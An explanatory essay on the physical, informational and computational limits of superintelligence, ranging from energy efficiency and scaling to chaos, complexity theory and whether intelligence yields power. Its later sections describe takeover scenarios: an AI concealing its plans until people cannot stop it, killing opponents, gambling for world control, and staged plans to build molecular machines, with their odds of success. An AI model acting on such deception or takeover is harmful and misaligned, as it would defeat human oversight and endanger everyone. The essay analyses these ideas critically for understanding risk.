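Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules per bit, according to *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). A joule can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits, as *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) also states. A watt is a joule per second, so one watt allows at most that many erasures per second.

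An arithmetic operation usually erases several bits. If a computer adds two numbers and keeps only the sum, nobody can recover the original numbers from it. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) allow for ten erasures per low-precision operation, so a watt could support about 3 × 10^19 operations a second.

| | Operations a second per watt | Power needed for 10^15 operations a second |
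|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 1.4 × 10^12 | 700 W |
| Human brain, at Carlsmith's central estimate | 5 × 10^13 | 20 W |
| Conventional chips at their likely limit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 3.4 W |
| Landauer limit | 3 × 10^19 | 0.00003 W |

The figure for conventional chips comes from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, which gives a 50% chance that they will stop improving once they are 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100. They would then be about six times as efficient as the brain, if the brain does 10^15 operations a second. If it does 10^17, the brain would be about 17 times as efficient as those chips.

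A data centre with a gigawatt for its chips, the output of a large power station, could match the computing power of about 1.4 million human brains using today's H100s. It could match nearly 300 million if conventional chips reached their likely efficiency limit, and 30 trillion at the Landauer limit.

It may also be possible to get past the Landauer limit with a reversible computer. The limit applies only when a computer destroys information, and a reversible computer would keep enough information at every step to work out its inputs from its outputs. When it adds two numbers, for example, it could keep the sum and one of the numbers, which is enough to recover the other. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) calls this the only way around the limit and says that such computations have no known minimum energy use. Nobody has built a practical reversible computer, and Cannell expects any such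 machine to be much larger, slower or less reliable.

### Is the brain already near the limit?

Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows at its temperature. The table shows a similar factor, 600,000. If he is right, hardware could keep improving for a very long time after matching the brain.

Cannell disagrees, and his argument in *Brain Efficiency* became one of the best-known technical cases against a sudden leap to superintelligence. He concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limits for its size, for three reasons:

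- A bit that costs only the Landauer minimum is too unreliable to use. To store it reliably takes up to 50 times as much energy.
- Signals lose energy along every wire, and the brain consists mostly of wiring. The wiring alone should need about 1 watt.
- Synapses handle graded signals, which take many charged particles to represent precisely. That adds 0.1 to 1 watt.

Cannell estimates that the brain actually uses about 10 watts, which would leave little room for improvement. An AI that matched the brain's efficiency would already have made most of the possible gains in hardware.

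In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, LessWrong user DaemonicSigil replied that these limits come from engineering, not physics. A computer can use plenty of energy to store a bit reliably, then recover most of it when erasing the bit. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. A machine also doesn't have to multiply with graded signals, as synapses do. DaemonicSigil calculates that a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could use less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with the roughly 6,000 Cannell had allowed.

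Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, the kind people know how to build, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. In a prize contest for the best technical criticism, a commenter called spxtr challenged even that narrower claim. He or she calculated from a real coaxial cable's specifications that it loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times less than the 10 femtojoules that Cannell had given as a theoretical minimum. This shows that the minimum isn't a law of nature, though it doesn't show that chips could do the same, because a coaxial cable is vastly thicker than the wires in a chip. The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, ended up "much more skeptical", according to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*.

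Carlsmith's advisers also doubted that the brain is close to the limit. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel thought the brain's computation was very unlikely to be anywhere near the limit. David Wolpert pointed out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its length, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020).

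The dispute matters less than it seems to, because an AI can use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A commenter in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* considers an AI that performs like a brain but uses 1,000 times as much power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $17,500 a year, which is less than many people earn. Birds fly further on a calorie than aeroplanes do, as another commenter observed, but aeroplanes burn jet fuel and fly much faster. Cannell's argument is strongest against the scenario he was attacking, in which an AI becomes vastly more capable within days on the hardware it already has. It is weak evidence about what a company could do with a few more years and the output of several power stations.

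### If intelligence is the logarithm of compute

The case that a superintelligence would need enormous amounts of compute relies on diminishing returns. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines a language model's accuracy as the reciprocal of its prediction error, and finds that accuracy rises with about the 1/20th power of compute. Doubling accuracy takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. *Intelligence = log(Compute)*, a post on the blog just a tourist, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, summed up the pattern in February 2025 by saying that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

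If that is right, each order of magnitude of effective compute adds the same amount of intelligence, which we can roughly estimate in IQ points. People's chance of correctly answering a typical intelligence test question rises from 10% to 90% over a range of about 50 IQ points. AI models' success rate on a typical benchmark rises from 10% to 90% with about a tenfold increase in effective compute. So perhaps a factor of ten in effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points.

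An AI that went from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would then need:

(1,000 − 100) ÷ 50 = 18 orders of magnitude

Better chips might supply five of the 18 orders of magnitude before they reach the Landauer limit, and better algorithms might supply another five. The remaining eight would have to come from using 100 million times as many chips and as much power. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, so using all of the world's electricity would have supplied at most three of the eight. Solar power on Earth could bring the total to about five, and the rest would require power stations in space.

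The slope of 50 points is a guess, and people who use it think the true value could be anywhere from 25 to 100.

| IQ points per factor of ten | Orders of magnitude from IQ 100 to 1,000 | Left after chips and algorithms supply ten | Orders of magnitude from IQ 100 to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36 | 26 | 8 |
| 50 | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| 100 | 9 | none | 2 |

If each tenfold increase in compute adds 25 IQ points, no civilisation powered by the Sun could build an AI with an IQ of 1,000. This would take another 26 orders of magnitude of compute, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that capturing the Sun's whole output would add only 14 to the world's AI compute. If each tenfold increase adds 100 points, the AI would need no extra power stations.

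The allowance for chips and algorithms matters just as much. Davidson and colleagues think better software could supply about 13 orders of magnitude instead of five, and better chips about six. The total of 19 would cover the 18 without any increase in power generation. To reach 13, they assume that training a future model would take 100,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, so matching the brain's efficiency would gain five orders of magnitude. They then add 4 to 12 for better data and methods than the brain's, and take the middle of the range. They describe the work as a rough research note, and the software figure is its least secure part, but the estimate of five orders of magnitude for algorithms is no better supported.

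### How far to trust the 50 points

An IQ of 1,000 has no agreed meaning. Psychologists usually define IQ by comparing people, with the average set at 100 and a standard deviation at 15 points. On that scale, the cleverest of eight billion people would score about 195, and 1,000 is 60 standard deviations above the average. One could extend the scale by having each extra 100 points mean that an AI reliably solves problems that AIs one level below cannot. But nobody has test questions for the upper levels, so nobody knows how much harder those problems are or how useful it would be to solve them.

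The estimate also depends heavily on how people design benchmarks. Designers leave out questions that every model can already answer, and they often mix easy and hard ones so that the test stays useful for longer. Scores take more orders of magnitude of compute to rise from 10% to 90% on a benchmark with a wide range of difficulty than on one with a narrow range. The slope of 50 points may therefore reflect the design of the tests as much as the abilities of AI.

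Exams that people also take avoid some of this. Redwood Research compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, and found that GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher. That is roughly 15 IQ points per order of magnitude, which is below the lowest value in the table. At that rate, reaching an IQ of 1,000 would take 60 orders of magnitude more effective compute. However, the people who sit such exams aren't a random sample of humanity, and Redwood Research stresses that the error bars are large.

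Differences between human brains suggest that greater intelligence may take less compute than the logarithmic argument implies. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* raises the puzzle that people differ widely in ability although their brains vary in size by less than a factor of two. At 50 points per order of magnitude, doubling a brain's size would add only 15 IQ points, but people with IQs of 55 and 145 are 90 points apart. Health and education account for part of the gap. Beyond that, either extra size adds much more than the logarithmic argument assumes, or some brains are about 30 times as efficient as others of the same size. Redwood Research tried the first interpretation and got 2 to 6 standard deviations, or 30 to 90 IQ points, per order of magnitude. The second interpretation would mean that large gains are available without extra compute.

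A new method could also change the slope, as the transformer did, and games show how much the slope can vary. Redwood Research guesses that the best Go program anyone could now train would have about 3 to 8 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first program to beat the best human player. It expects that program to easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. This example shows that returns don't have to shrink just above the human level, though progress in Go is probably faster than in most of science because the rules are simple and a program can practice without limit.

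A superintelligence could have an IQ well below 1,000. An IQ of 300 should be enough to meet Bostrom's definition, since it would be about 100 points above the cleverest person alive. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 50 IQ points, an AI that starts at 100 would need four such increases to reach 300. Effective compute has been growing roughly tenfold a year, so that would take about four years at the present pace. It would take about eight years if each increase added 25 points, or 13 years if it added 15, the figure from the exam comparison.

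A developer can also use compute for things that IQ doesn't measure. Redwood Research suggests that each additional order of magnitude of compute could provide three times as many copies of an AI, a 25% increase in speed and 1.2 standard deviations of ability, all at the same time. Six orders of magnitude would provide roughly 700 times as many copies, each working about four times as fast and seven standard deviations more able. Its median guess is that better software alone could produce gains that large in the first year after AI fully automates research at an AI company.

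## What could no amount of intelligence do?

No amount of compute would let a superintelligence forecast next year's storms day by day, learn facts that its data don't contain, or write a program that finds every fault in every other program. These limits rule out omniscience, which hardly anyone expects of AI, but they matter more for plans in which an AI works everything out in advance and succeeds at the first attempt.

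### The twelfth bounce

No amount of intelligence could predict a chaotic system far into the future, because nobody can measure anything exactly and tiny errors in such a system grow exponentially. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that would see the future as clearly as the past, but he assumed it knew where everything in the universe was and which forces acted on it.

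Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works this out for a simplified pinball table. A ball bounces without friction between three round discs, each with a radius (R) of 2 cm and a gap (L) of 5 cm to the next. Suppose the ball starts a tiny distance e to one side of its intended path:

1. It hits the curved disc at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The difference in angle is at least e/R.
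2. The bounce doubles this difference to 2e/R.
3. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, it is at least L × 2e/R from its intended path, which comes to 5e.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, then after 12 bounces it is:

5^12 × 10^−10 metres = 2.4 cm

That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it.

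| Error at launch | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| 1 nanometre | 11 |
| Width of an atom | 12 |

Predicting each extra bounce takes five times the precision. Improving precision from a millimetre to the width of an atom, a ten-million-fold gain, lets us predict ten more bounces.

Heninger argues that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width, which seems too strict. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle alone would allow roughly ten million times more precision, though heat and rough surfaces would limit precision long before that. But correcting this would make only about ten more bounces predictable, so his main conclusion still holds.

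Good pinball players avoid the problem by catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flipper, so the ball rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. An AI could also correct errors as they arose. If it could nudge the ball back to within a micrometre of its path after every bounce, the error would never grow much beyond five micrometres, however long the ball kept bouncing.

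Averages often remain predictable too. Records show how often it rains in Paris in March, even though nobody can forecast whether it will rain there on 1 March 2030.

### An extra day's warning of a hurricane

The weather is chaotic, so a detailed forecast for more than about ten days ahead is less accurate than a guess from historical averages. Within those ten days, AI has greatly improved forecasts. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). Up to 6 September, the model had also predicted the paths of the season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, according to Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September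 2026).

An extra day of warning is valuable to a city that has to evacuate, but each further day is harder to gain. Suppose that forecast errors doubled every day. One more day of warning would then require half the initial error, ten more days about a thousandth of it, and 30 more days a billionth. Real errors grow less regularly, but forecasters can probably achieve the first few halvings with better models and existing observations. Later ones would need far denser measurements of the atmosphere.

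People cope with weather they can't foresee by building roofs and sea walls, and an AI could do the same. It may also be able to deal with people without predicting their behaviour far ahead. Single neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how much this affects a whole brain. If it affects behaviour a lot, no AI could predict in detail what someone will do next month, but it could still talk to them every day and adjust its approach.

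### Three frames of a falling apple

A superintelligence would also need evidence. In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. In the story, a world full of Einsteins receives pictures from another universe, studies each for ten years, and works out much of that universe's physics from the first few.

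Yudkowsky accepts that there is a theoretical limit. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the possibilities, so 20 bits can at best narrow a million equally likely theories down to one. But each picture in the story contains more than four million bits. A computer program could probably state the equations of general relativity in about a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, so by that count one picture is more than enough to identify them.

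The computational physicist who writes as titotal objects that most of those bits have nothing to do with gravity. Two apples falling side by side attract each other, as Newton's law says all masses do, but they don't visibly move closer, which looks like evidence against the law. If each apple weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons, several billion times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds it would move each apple 1.3 nanometres, or about a dozen atoms. Titotal's essay gives a figure for this distance that is roughly ten times smaller, because it doesn't divide by the apple's mass.

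Simpler theories fit the video better. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple. Astronomers needed centuries of observations of Mercury and photographs of a solar eclipse to tell general relativity from Newton's theory. At the end, titotal revealed that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics made without using either theory of gravity.

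The two sides are partly discussing different claims. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI could work out which theory is likely to be true, and the video clearly isn't enough for that. Yudkowsky may be right if he meant only that general relativity would be on the AI's list of possible theories. But a machine that lists every short set of equations would include general relativity before seeing the video, and the video would barely help it choose among them.

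A real AI can read about general relativity on Wikipedia, so the dispute matters mainly for discoveries that nobody has made yet. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 essay by a pseudonymous researcher who has worked at Amazon and Google Brain, describes two limits on such discoveries. The first is that data support only some conclusions. If a man has three siblings and mentions only that the first is male and the second female, no intellect can deduce the sex of the third. The second is that reaching the supported conclusions takes time. Each step builds on earlier ones, so a machine that starts with no knowledge can't become superintelligent at once.

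The essay doesn't deny that superintelligence is possible, but one commenter thought it exaggerated how slow learning must be. The commenter said that Google DeepMind's AlphaZero could reach a superhuman level at chess or Go in an afternoon, given only the rules. But AlphaZero had the unusual advantage that the rules determine the result of every move, so it could generate as many practice games as it needed. An AI studying a disease doesn't have a set of rules like this, so it needs data from patients.

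Yudkowsky's best reply is that a limit can be very high. A supernova's power is limited, he points out, but a flame-retardant suit would not protect anyone from it.

### Why rewriting its own code wouldn't be enough

The need for data is also an argument against an intelligence explosion. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) treats prediction as an essential part of intelligence and says that prediction depends on accurate calculation, speed, starting beliefs and data. A machine can rewrite its code to improve its calculations until they are perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allows. But it has no intelligent way to improve its starting beliefs without evidence, and it has to interact with the world to get better data.

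Suppose that a drug cures either 50% or 60% of patients, and that both seem equally likely at first. If 6 of the first 10 patients recover, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, gives this probability that the true figure is 60%:

(0.6^6 × 0.4^4) ÷ (0.6^6 × 0.4^4 + 0.5^10) = 55%

Even a perfect reasoner could be no more confident than that, and rewriting its code wouldn't help. If 60 of 100 patients recover, the probability rises to 88%. If 600 of 1,000 do, it rises to nearly 100%.

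Benthall concludes that self-modification alone can't produce an explosion, but calls his case "not a decisive argument" because a machine might also acquire hardware and data. He shows that better code must eventually stop helping, but he doesn't show that this will happen soon. Algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year, so developers apparently still have room to improve it. His claim about starting beliefs is also weaker than it looks, because a neural network's design works somewhat like a set of starting beliefs. The transformer shows that researchers can find much better designs, although they had to test them on data.

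### Questions no program can always answer

There are problems that no computer can solve, even with all the data. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose there were such a program, called H. We could then write a second program that uses H to predict whether it will itself finish, and then does the opposite, so H's prediction would be wrong.

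Rice's theorem extends this result to almost every question about what programs compute. An AI therefore couldn't have a general test for whether any possible successor would behave as it wanted. It could still prove things about particular programs, and it could choose to build only successors it knew how to check. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) observes that people understand most well-designed programs but can mostly judge a neural network only by its inputs and outputs. An AI that wanted a provably safe successor might have to give up the kind of design that made it intelligent.

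### Easy to check, hard to find

A computer could eventually solve many other problems, but perhaps not in any useful time. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, because it contains only 44,850 pairs. But three billion users can form about 10^2,229 groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

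Problems whose answers are easy to check belong to a class called NP. Those that computers can solve quickly belong to P, where "quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No one knows whether the two classes are the same, which is called the P versus NP question. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Two examples are finding the largest group of mutual friends and finding the shortest route through a list of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem.

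Most experts believe that P and NP are different, in which case no AI could solve every NP-hard problem quickly, though often it wouldn't need to. For example, a fast method can find a route through a set of cities that is at most 50% longer than the shortest one, provided that going directly between two cities is never longer than taking a detour. Practical tools usually do far better. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that we are running out of real-world problems, other than breaking codes, for which we would still need P to equal NP.

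Approximation also has limits. A problem called 3-SAT consists of yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions. Each condition specifies answers for three of the choices and is met if at least one of them matches. Random guesses meet seven-eighths of the conditions on average, because all three guesses are wrong only one time in eight. If P and NP are different, no fast method can guarantee more than seven-eighths on every list, even when all the conditions can be met at once.

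### The hypothesis that fell in October 2026

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stricter limit, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It holds that any method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest lists, where n is the number of choices and c is a constant above zero. If this is true, each extra choice multiplies the work by a fixed factor.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof by its AI that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic released another. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's method takes roughly this many steps, leaving out constants:

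2^(n log log n ÷ √log n)

The exponent still grows with n, but it eventually stays below any fixed fraction of n, so no constant c can satisfy the hypothesis.

Many older arguments about what computers can't do relied on the hypothesis or on a stronger version, which was refuted along with it. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that trying every group of k people is close to the fastest way to find k mutual friends. The stronger version implied that for some problems on long lists, no method could be much faster than comparing every pair of items. These arguments no longer work, but Computational Complexity stresses that their conclusions may still be true.

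The argument that a superintelligence would need exponential time to solve 3-SAT is wrong. An argument that assumes only that P and NP are different still holds, but it rules out less than people tend to think. The table compares the number of steps three hypothetical methods would take.

| Yes-or-no choices (n) | n³ steps | n^(log₂ n) steps | 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^6 | 10^13 | 10^30 |
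| 1,000 | 10^9 | 10^30 | 10^301 |
| 10,000 | 10^12 | 10^53 | 10^3,010 |

At 10^15 steps a second, about the speed of one H100 chip, the slowest method would need about 40 million years for 100 choices. With ten times as many chips, it could handle only three more choices in the same time. The middle method would need a hundredth of a second for 100 choices. If P and NP are different, no method for 3-SAT can be as fast as the first column for every n, but one like the middle column could still exist.

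OpenAI's method is nowhere near that fast and has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even its best version tries every combination unless a list has at least 2^131,071 choices and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a list. The method also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating the problem into 3-SAT creates too many choices. A simple translation for 100 cities has 10,000 choices, one for each city in each position. Even if a new 3-SAT method cut the steps from 2^10,000 to 2^1,000, the best existing method for routes would still be faster, at about 2^100 steps.

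The refutation matters more as a warning about unproved limits, since computer scientists relied on this one for 27 years. The halting problem is different because Turing's result is a theorem, which no AI can overturn. P versus NP lies in between. Fortnow firmly believes that the two classes differ, but doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". One of his readers replied that AI may soon do centuries of mathematical research in months, which makes such confidence hard to justify.

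AI has also strengthened the case for some limits. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI proved the unique games conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation is NP-hard.

### Why an AI would still need a laboratory

An AI that knows the laws of physics can't always calculate what follows from them. Schrödinger's equation determines how the electrons in a material behave, but every electron affects every other, so a computer has to store 10^(3N) numbers to describe N electrons exactly on a grid with ten points in each direction. The 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, would require 10^84 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

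Physicists use approximations instead, for example to calculate a material's band gap. This is a range of energies that the material's electrons can't have, and it determines the colour of an LED and how much light a solar cell absorbs. A fast method called LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. A method called GW is much more accurate but far slower. If a computer takes one minute to apply LDA to 100 electrons, the times are roughly as follows.

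| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even GW isn't exact. In results that Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues published in 2006, its band gaps were off by about 8% for diamond and about 11% for zinc oxide. Methods have improved since then, and AI may find better ones, but a fast and accurate method may not exist for every material.

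More compute would help a great deal with the approximations. A computer 100,000 times as powerful would cut the 19,000 years to about ten weeks. The same increase wouldn't be enough to add two more electrons to the exact calculation.

Real materials also contain impurities and defects that nobody can deduce from theory, so someone has to measure them. Calculation can still save a lot of laboratory work. A chemist with 10,000 candidate materials can narrow them to 1,000 with a crude calculation and to 100 with a better one, and then make only those 100.

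This matters for scenarios in which an AI takes over the world within days. In *That Alien Message*, people inside a simulation design molecular machines by calculation alone. They send instructions to laboratories outside and persuade someone to mix the products, which assemble themselves into the machines. Yudkowsky later described a similar plan by which a real AI might kill everyone. Each stage of such a plan depends on predictions about molecules, living bodies or people, and errors at one stage carry over into the next. If each of five stages has an 80% chance of working untested, the whole plan has a 33% chance. At 50% a stage, the chance falls to 3%.

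Experiments would improve those odds. If each attempt at a stage has an independent 50% chance of success and the AI can make five attempts at each stage, the whole plan has an 85% chance of working. The plan could still be stopped, because each attempt takes time, equipment, premises and usually staff, and gives people a chance to notice it.

### Getting by without perfect foresight

An AI can succeed without overcoming these limits if it copes with them better than its rivals do. If even the best possible forecaster could predict a market correctly only 51% of the time, a trader with that accuracy would still have about a 98% chance of finishing ahead after 10,000 independent even-money bets of equal size.

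An AI with plenty of laboratories could also run many experiments at once, which works best when the experiments don't depend on one another. A thousand laboratories that each test a different drug for a year will have a thousand answers, but they can't finish one of those year-long tests in nine hours by dividing it among themselves.

Suppose instead that a project takes 20 experiments in a row, each lasting a month, and that each yes-or-no result determines what to try next. The AI could save time by running every experiment it might need for the next five steps at once. Each round would take 31 experiments, so four rounds would finish the project in four months with 124 experiments instead of 20. To finish in one month, it would need more than a million. The number of experiments therefore rises steeply as the AI tries to go faster, unless it can predict most of the results and skip the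 branches it won't need.

An AI can also choose plans that don't depend on long-range predictions. A business that checks its sales every day and drops whatever isn't working doesn't have to know what customers will want in ten years. Similarly, an AI could keep money in reserve, pursue several plans at once and avoid steps it can't undo. Such plans are usually slower than a single, perfectly planned move and easier for others to notice.

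Greater intelligence doesn't help in some contests. A careful child can force a draw at noughts and crosses against any machine, and no machine can do better than chance at rock, paper, scissors against a person who chooses each move by rolling a die. There is much more room to outperform people in science, business and war, because nobody does them anywhere near perfectly.

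## Would being far more intelligent give an AI godlike power?

An AI that planned wars better than any general would still have no army unless it built one or somebody gave it one. Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that companies and countries are racing to build superhuman AI because they believe that "intelligence = power" and expect to hold that power. He thinks the winner would be disappointed, because no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence. Many sceptics doubt that intelligence equals power.

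### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* contains the standard argument that a lead in AI could turn into control of the world. He calls a lead in technology and other resources a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is large enough for complete world domination, as Katja Grace explains in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. One AI project is a few months or years ahead of its rivals, as leading projects in other technologies have been.
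2. Its AI starts to improve very quickly, so the short lead in time becomes a huge lead in ability.
3. The AI becomes far better than people at the skills that bring power, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and inventing technology.
4. It hides its plans for as long as people could still stop it.
5. When they no longer can, it acts openly and becomes the world's only top-level decision-maker, which Bostrom calls a singleton.

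*Superintelligence 8*, the next guide in the same series, adds that the AI might start by killing people to remove opposition.

How much of an advantage a lead gives depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one behind the other, and ability doubles at regular intervals. The table shows how many times as able the leader would be as the follower.

| Time for ability to double | One month ahead | Six months ahead | Two years ahead |
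|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.06 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 4 | 256 |
| 1 month | 2 | 64 | 17 million |

A six-month lead is a modest advantage in the top row and an enormous one in the bottom row. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on something close to an intelligence explosion. The lead shrinks if the follower can steal the leader's work, and it disappears if both projects reach the same ceiling.

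Paul Christiano made the main economic objection in a guest note for Grace's guide. New technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them, because the group earns more by selling them. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought unlikely. Even that increase would give the team the equivalent of only $10 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the world's output.

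The objection has weakened since 2014 because budgets have grown. A company that invests $200 billion a year, as the biggest technology companies now do, would reach the same $10 trillion with a 50-fold gain. One of Christiano's readers also pointed out that an AI wouldn't need to outproduce everyone if it could take over a few armies or steal what others made. Christiano replied that governments are more likely to confiscate a successful firm's assets than the firm is to steal the world's.

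Grace adds that copies of one AI could do more valuable work than all of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because they might work for thousands of different owners. This usually happens with new technology. Electric motors, for example, do far more physical work than people, but they aren't a side in any conflict.

Someone with a decisive advantage might also choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't try to take over the world, though it may not have had enough bombs to succeed. Bostrom thinks an AI might be less restrained. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* explains that people are reluctant to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. An AI might not share that reluctance.

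Suppose an AI controls a thousandth of the world's resources and values every extra unit equally. A plan with a 1% chance of winning everything and a 99% chance of losing everything is then worth ten times as much to it as keeping what it has. But this applies only to an AI that could always use more resources to further its goals. An AI that wanted to finish a particular project, and already had the means to do so, would have good reason to refuse the gamble.

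### Were the conquistadors cleverer?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their companion site, If Anyone Builds It, that groups of people have repeatedly used fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate others. They give the Spanish conquistadors as an example. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. The Spanish had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered, whereas an AI could think far faster than anyone and copy itself.

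*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives the most detailed version of the comparison. It adds Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo says he isn't a historian and that a few case studies prove nothing about AI.

Disease is an alternative explanation, and it fits Peru well. An epidemic, probably of smallpox, reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, and two of his other sons then fought a civil war that was just ending when the Spanish arrived. Mexico is a less clear case, because Cortés had already defeated larger armies, made his most important alliance and taken the Aztec ruler Moctezuma prisoner before smallpox arrived in 1520. But the Aztecs then drove him out of their capital with heavy losses, and he took it only after an epidemic had ravaged the city.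 The disease also killed many of his allies. No such epidemic helped Albuquerque, but he captured ports rather than inland empires.

Allies probably mattered even more. About a thousand Spaniards took part in the final siege, alongside tens of thousands of indigenous soldiers. Many of these soldiers came from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs that could probably have destroyed Cortés's small force on its own. According to *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, the Tlaxcalans gained exemptions from tribute, the right to bear arms and somewhat better jobs than other groups. But they had also helped put a foreign power in charge of the whole region, including Tlaxcala.

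Kokotajlo accepts that the Spanish needed local help, but expects an AI could find it too. In a comment on Grace's guide, he suggests that a takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI as strategic adviser to one of them. The most useful lesson of the comparison is that someone who wants to rule the world doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else combined, as long as the others can't unite.

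The conquistadors' victories are much weaker evidence about intelligence, though. They won with steel, horses, ships and experience of war, and by exploiting divisions among local peoples. They are also examples selected for success. When Pánfilo de Narváez took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, only four survived. An AI would also start in a much weaker position than Cortés in one respect, because its opponents would control the chips, electricity and repairs it depended on. According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open several questions, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

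### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the hairless ape

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in 2017 that intelligence doesn't work like a superpower. Yudkowsky answered him almost paragraph by paragraph in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

Chollet argues that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, along with a body, a culture and an environment. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because it is built for hands and a moving head. Children who grow up without human company don't learn to talk or think as other people do. He writes that a smart person raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". A superhuman brain in an ordinary human body would therefore probably achieve no more than a clever person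 does.

Yudkowsky answers that people have walked on the Moon even though they never evolved to live there. He agrees that any mind needs some experience of a new environment, but not necessarily very much. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from nothing in three days and surpassed everything people had discovered about the game. But it learned by rapidly playing huge numbers of games against itself, and an AI could not learn how a ministry or a steelworks operates that way.

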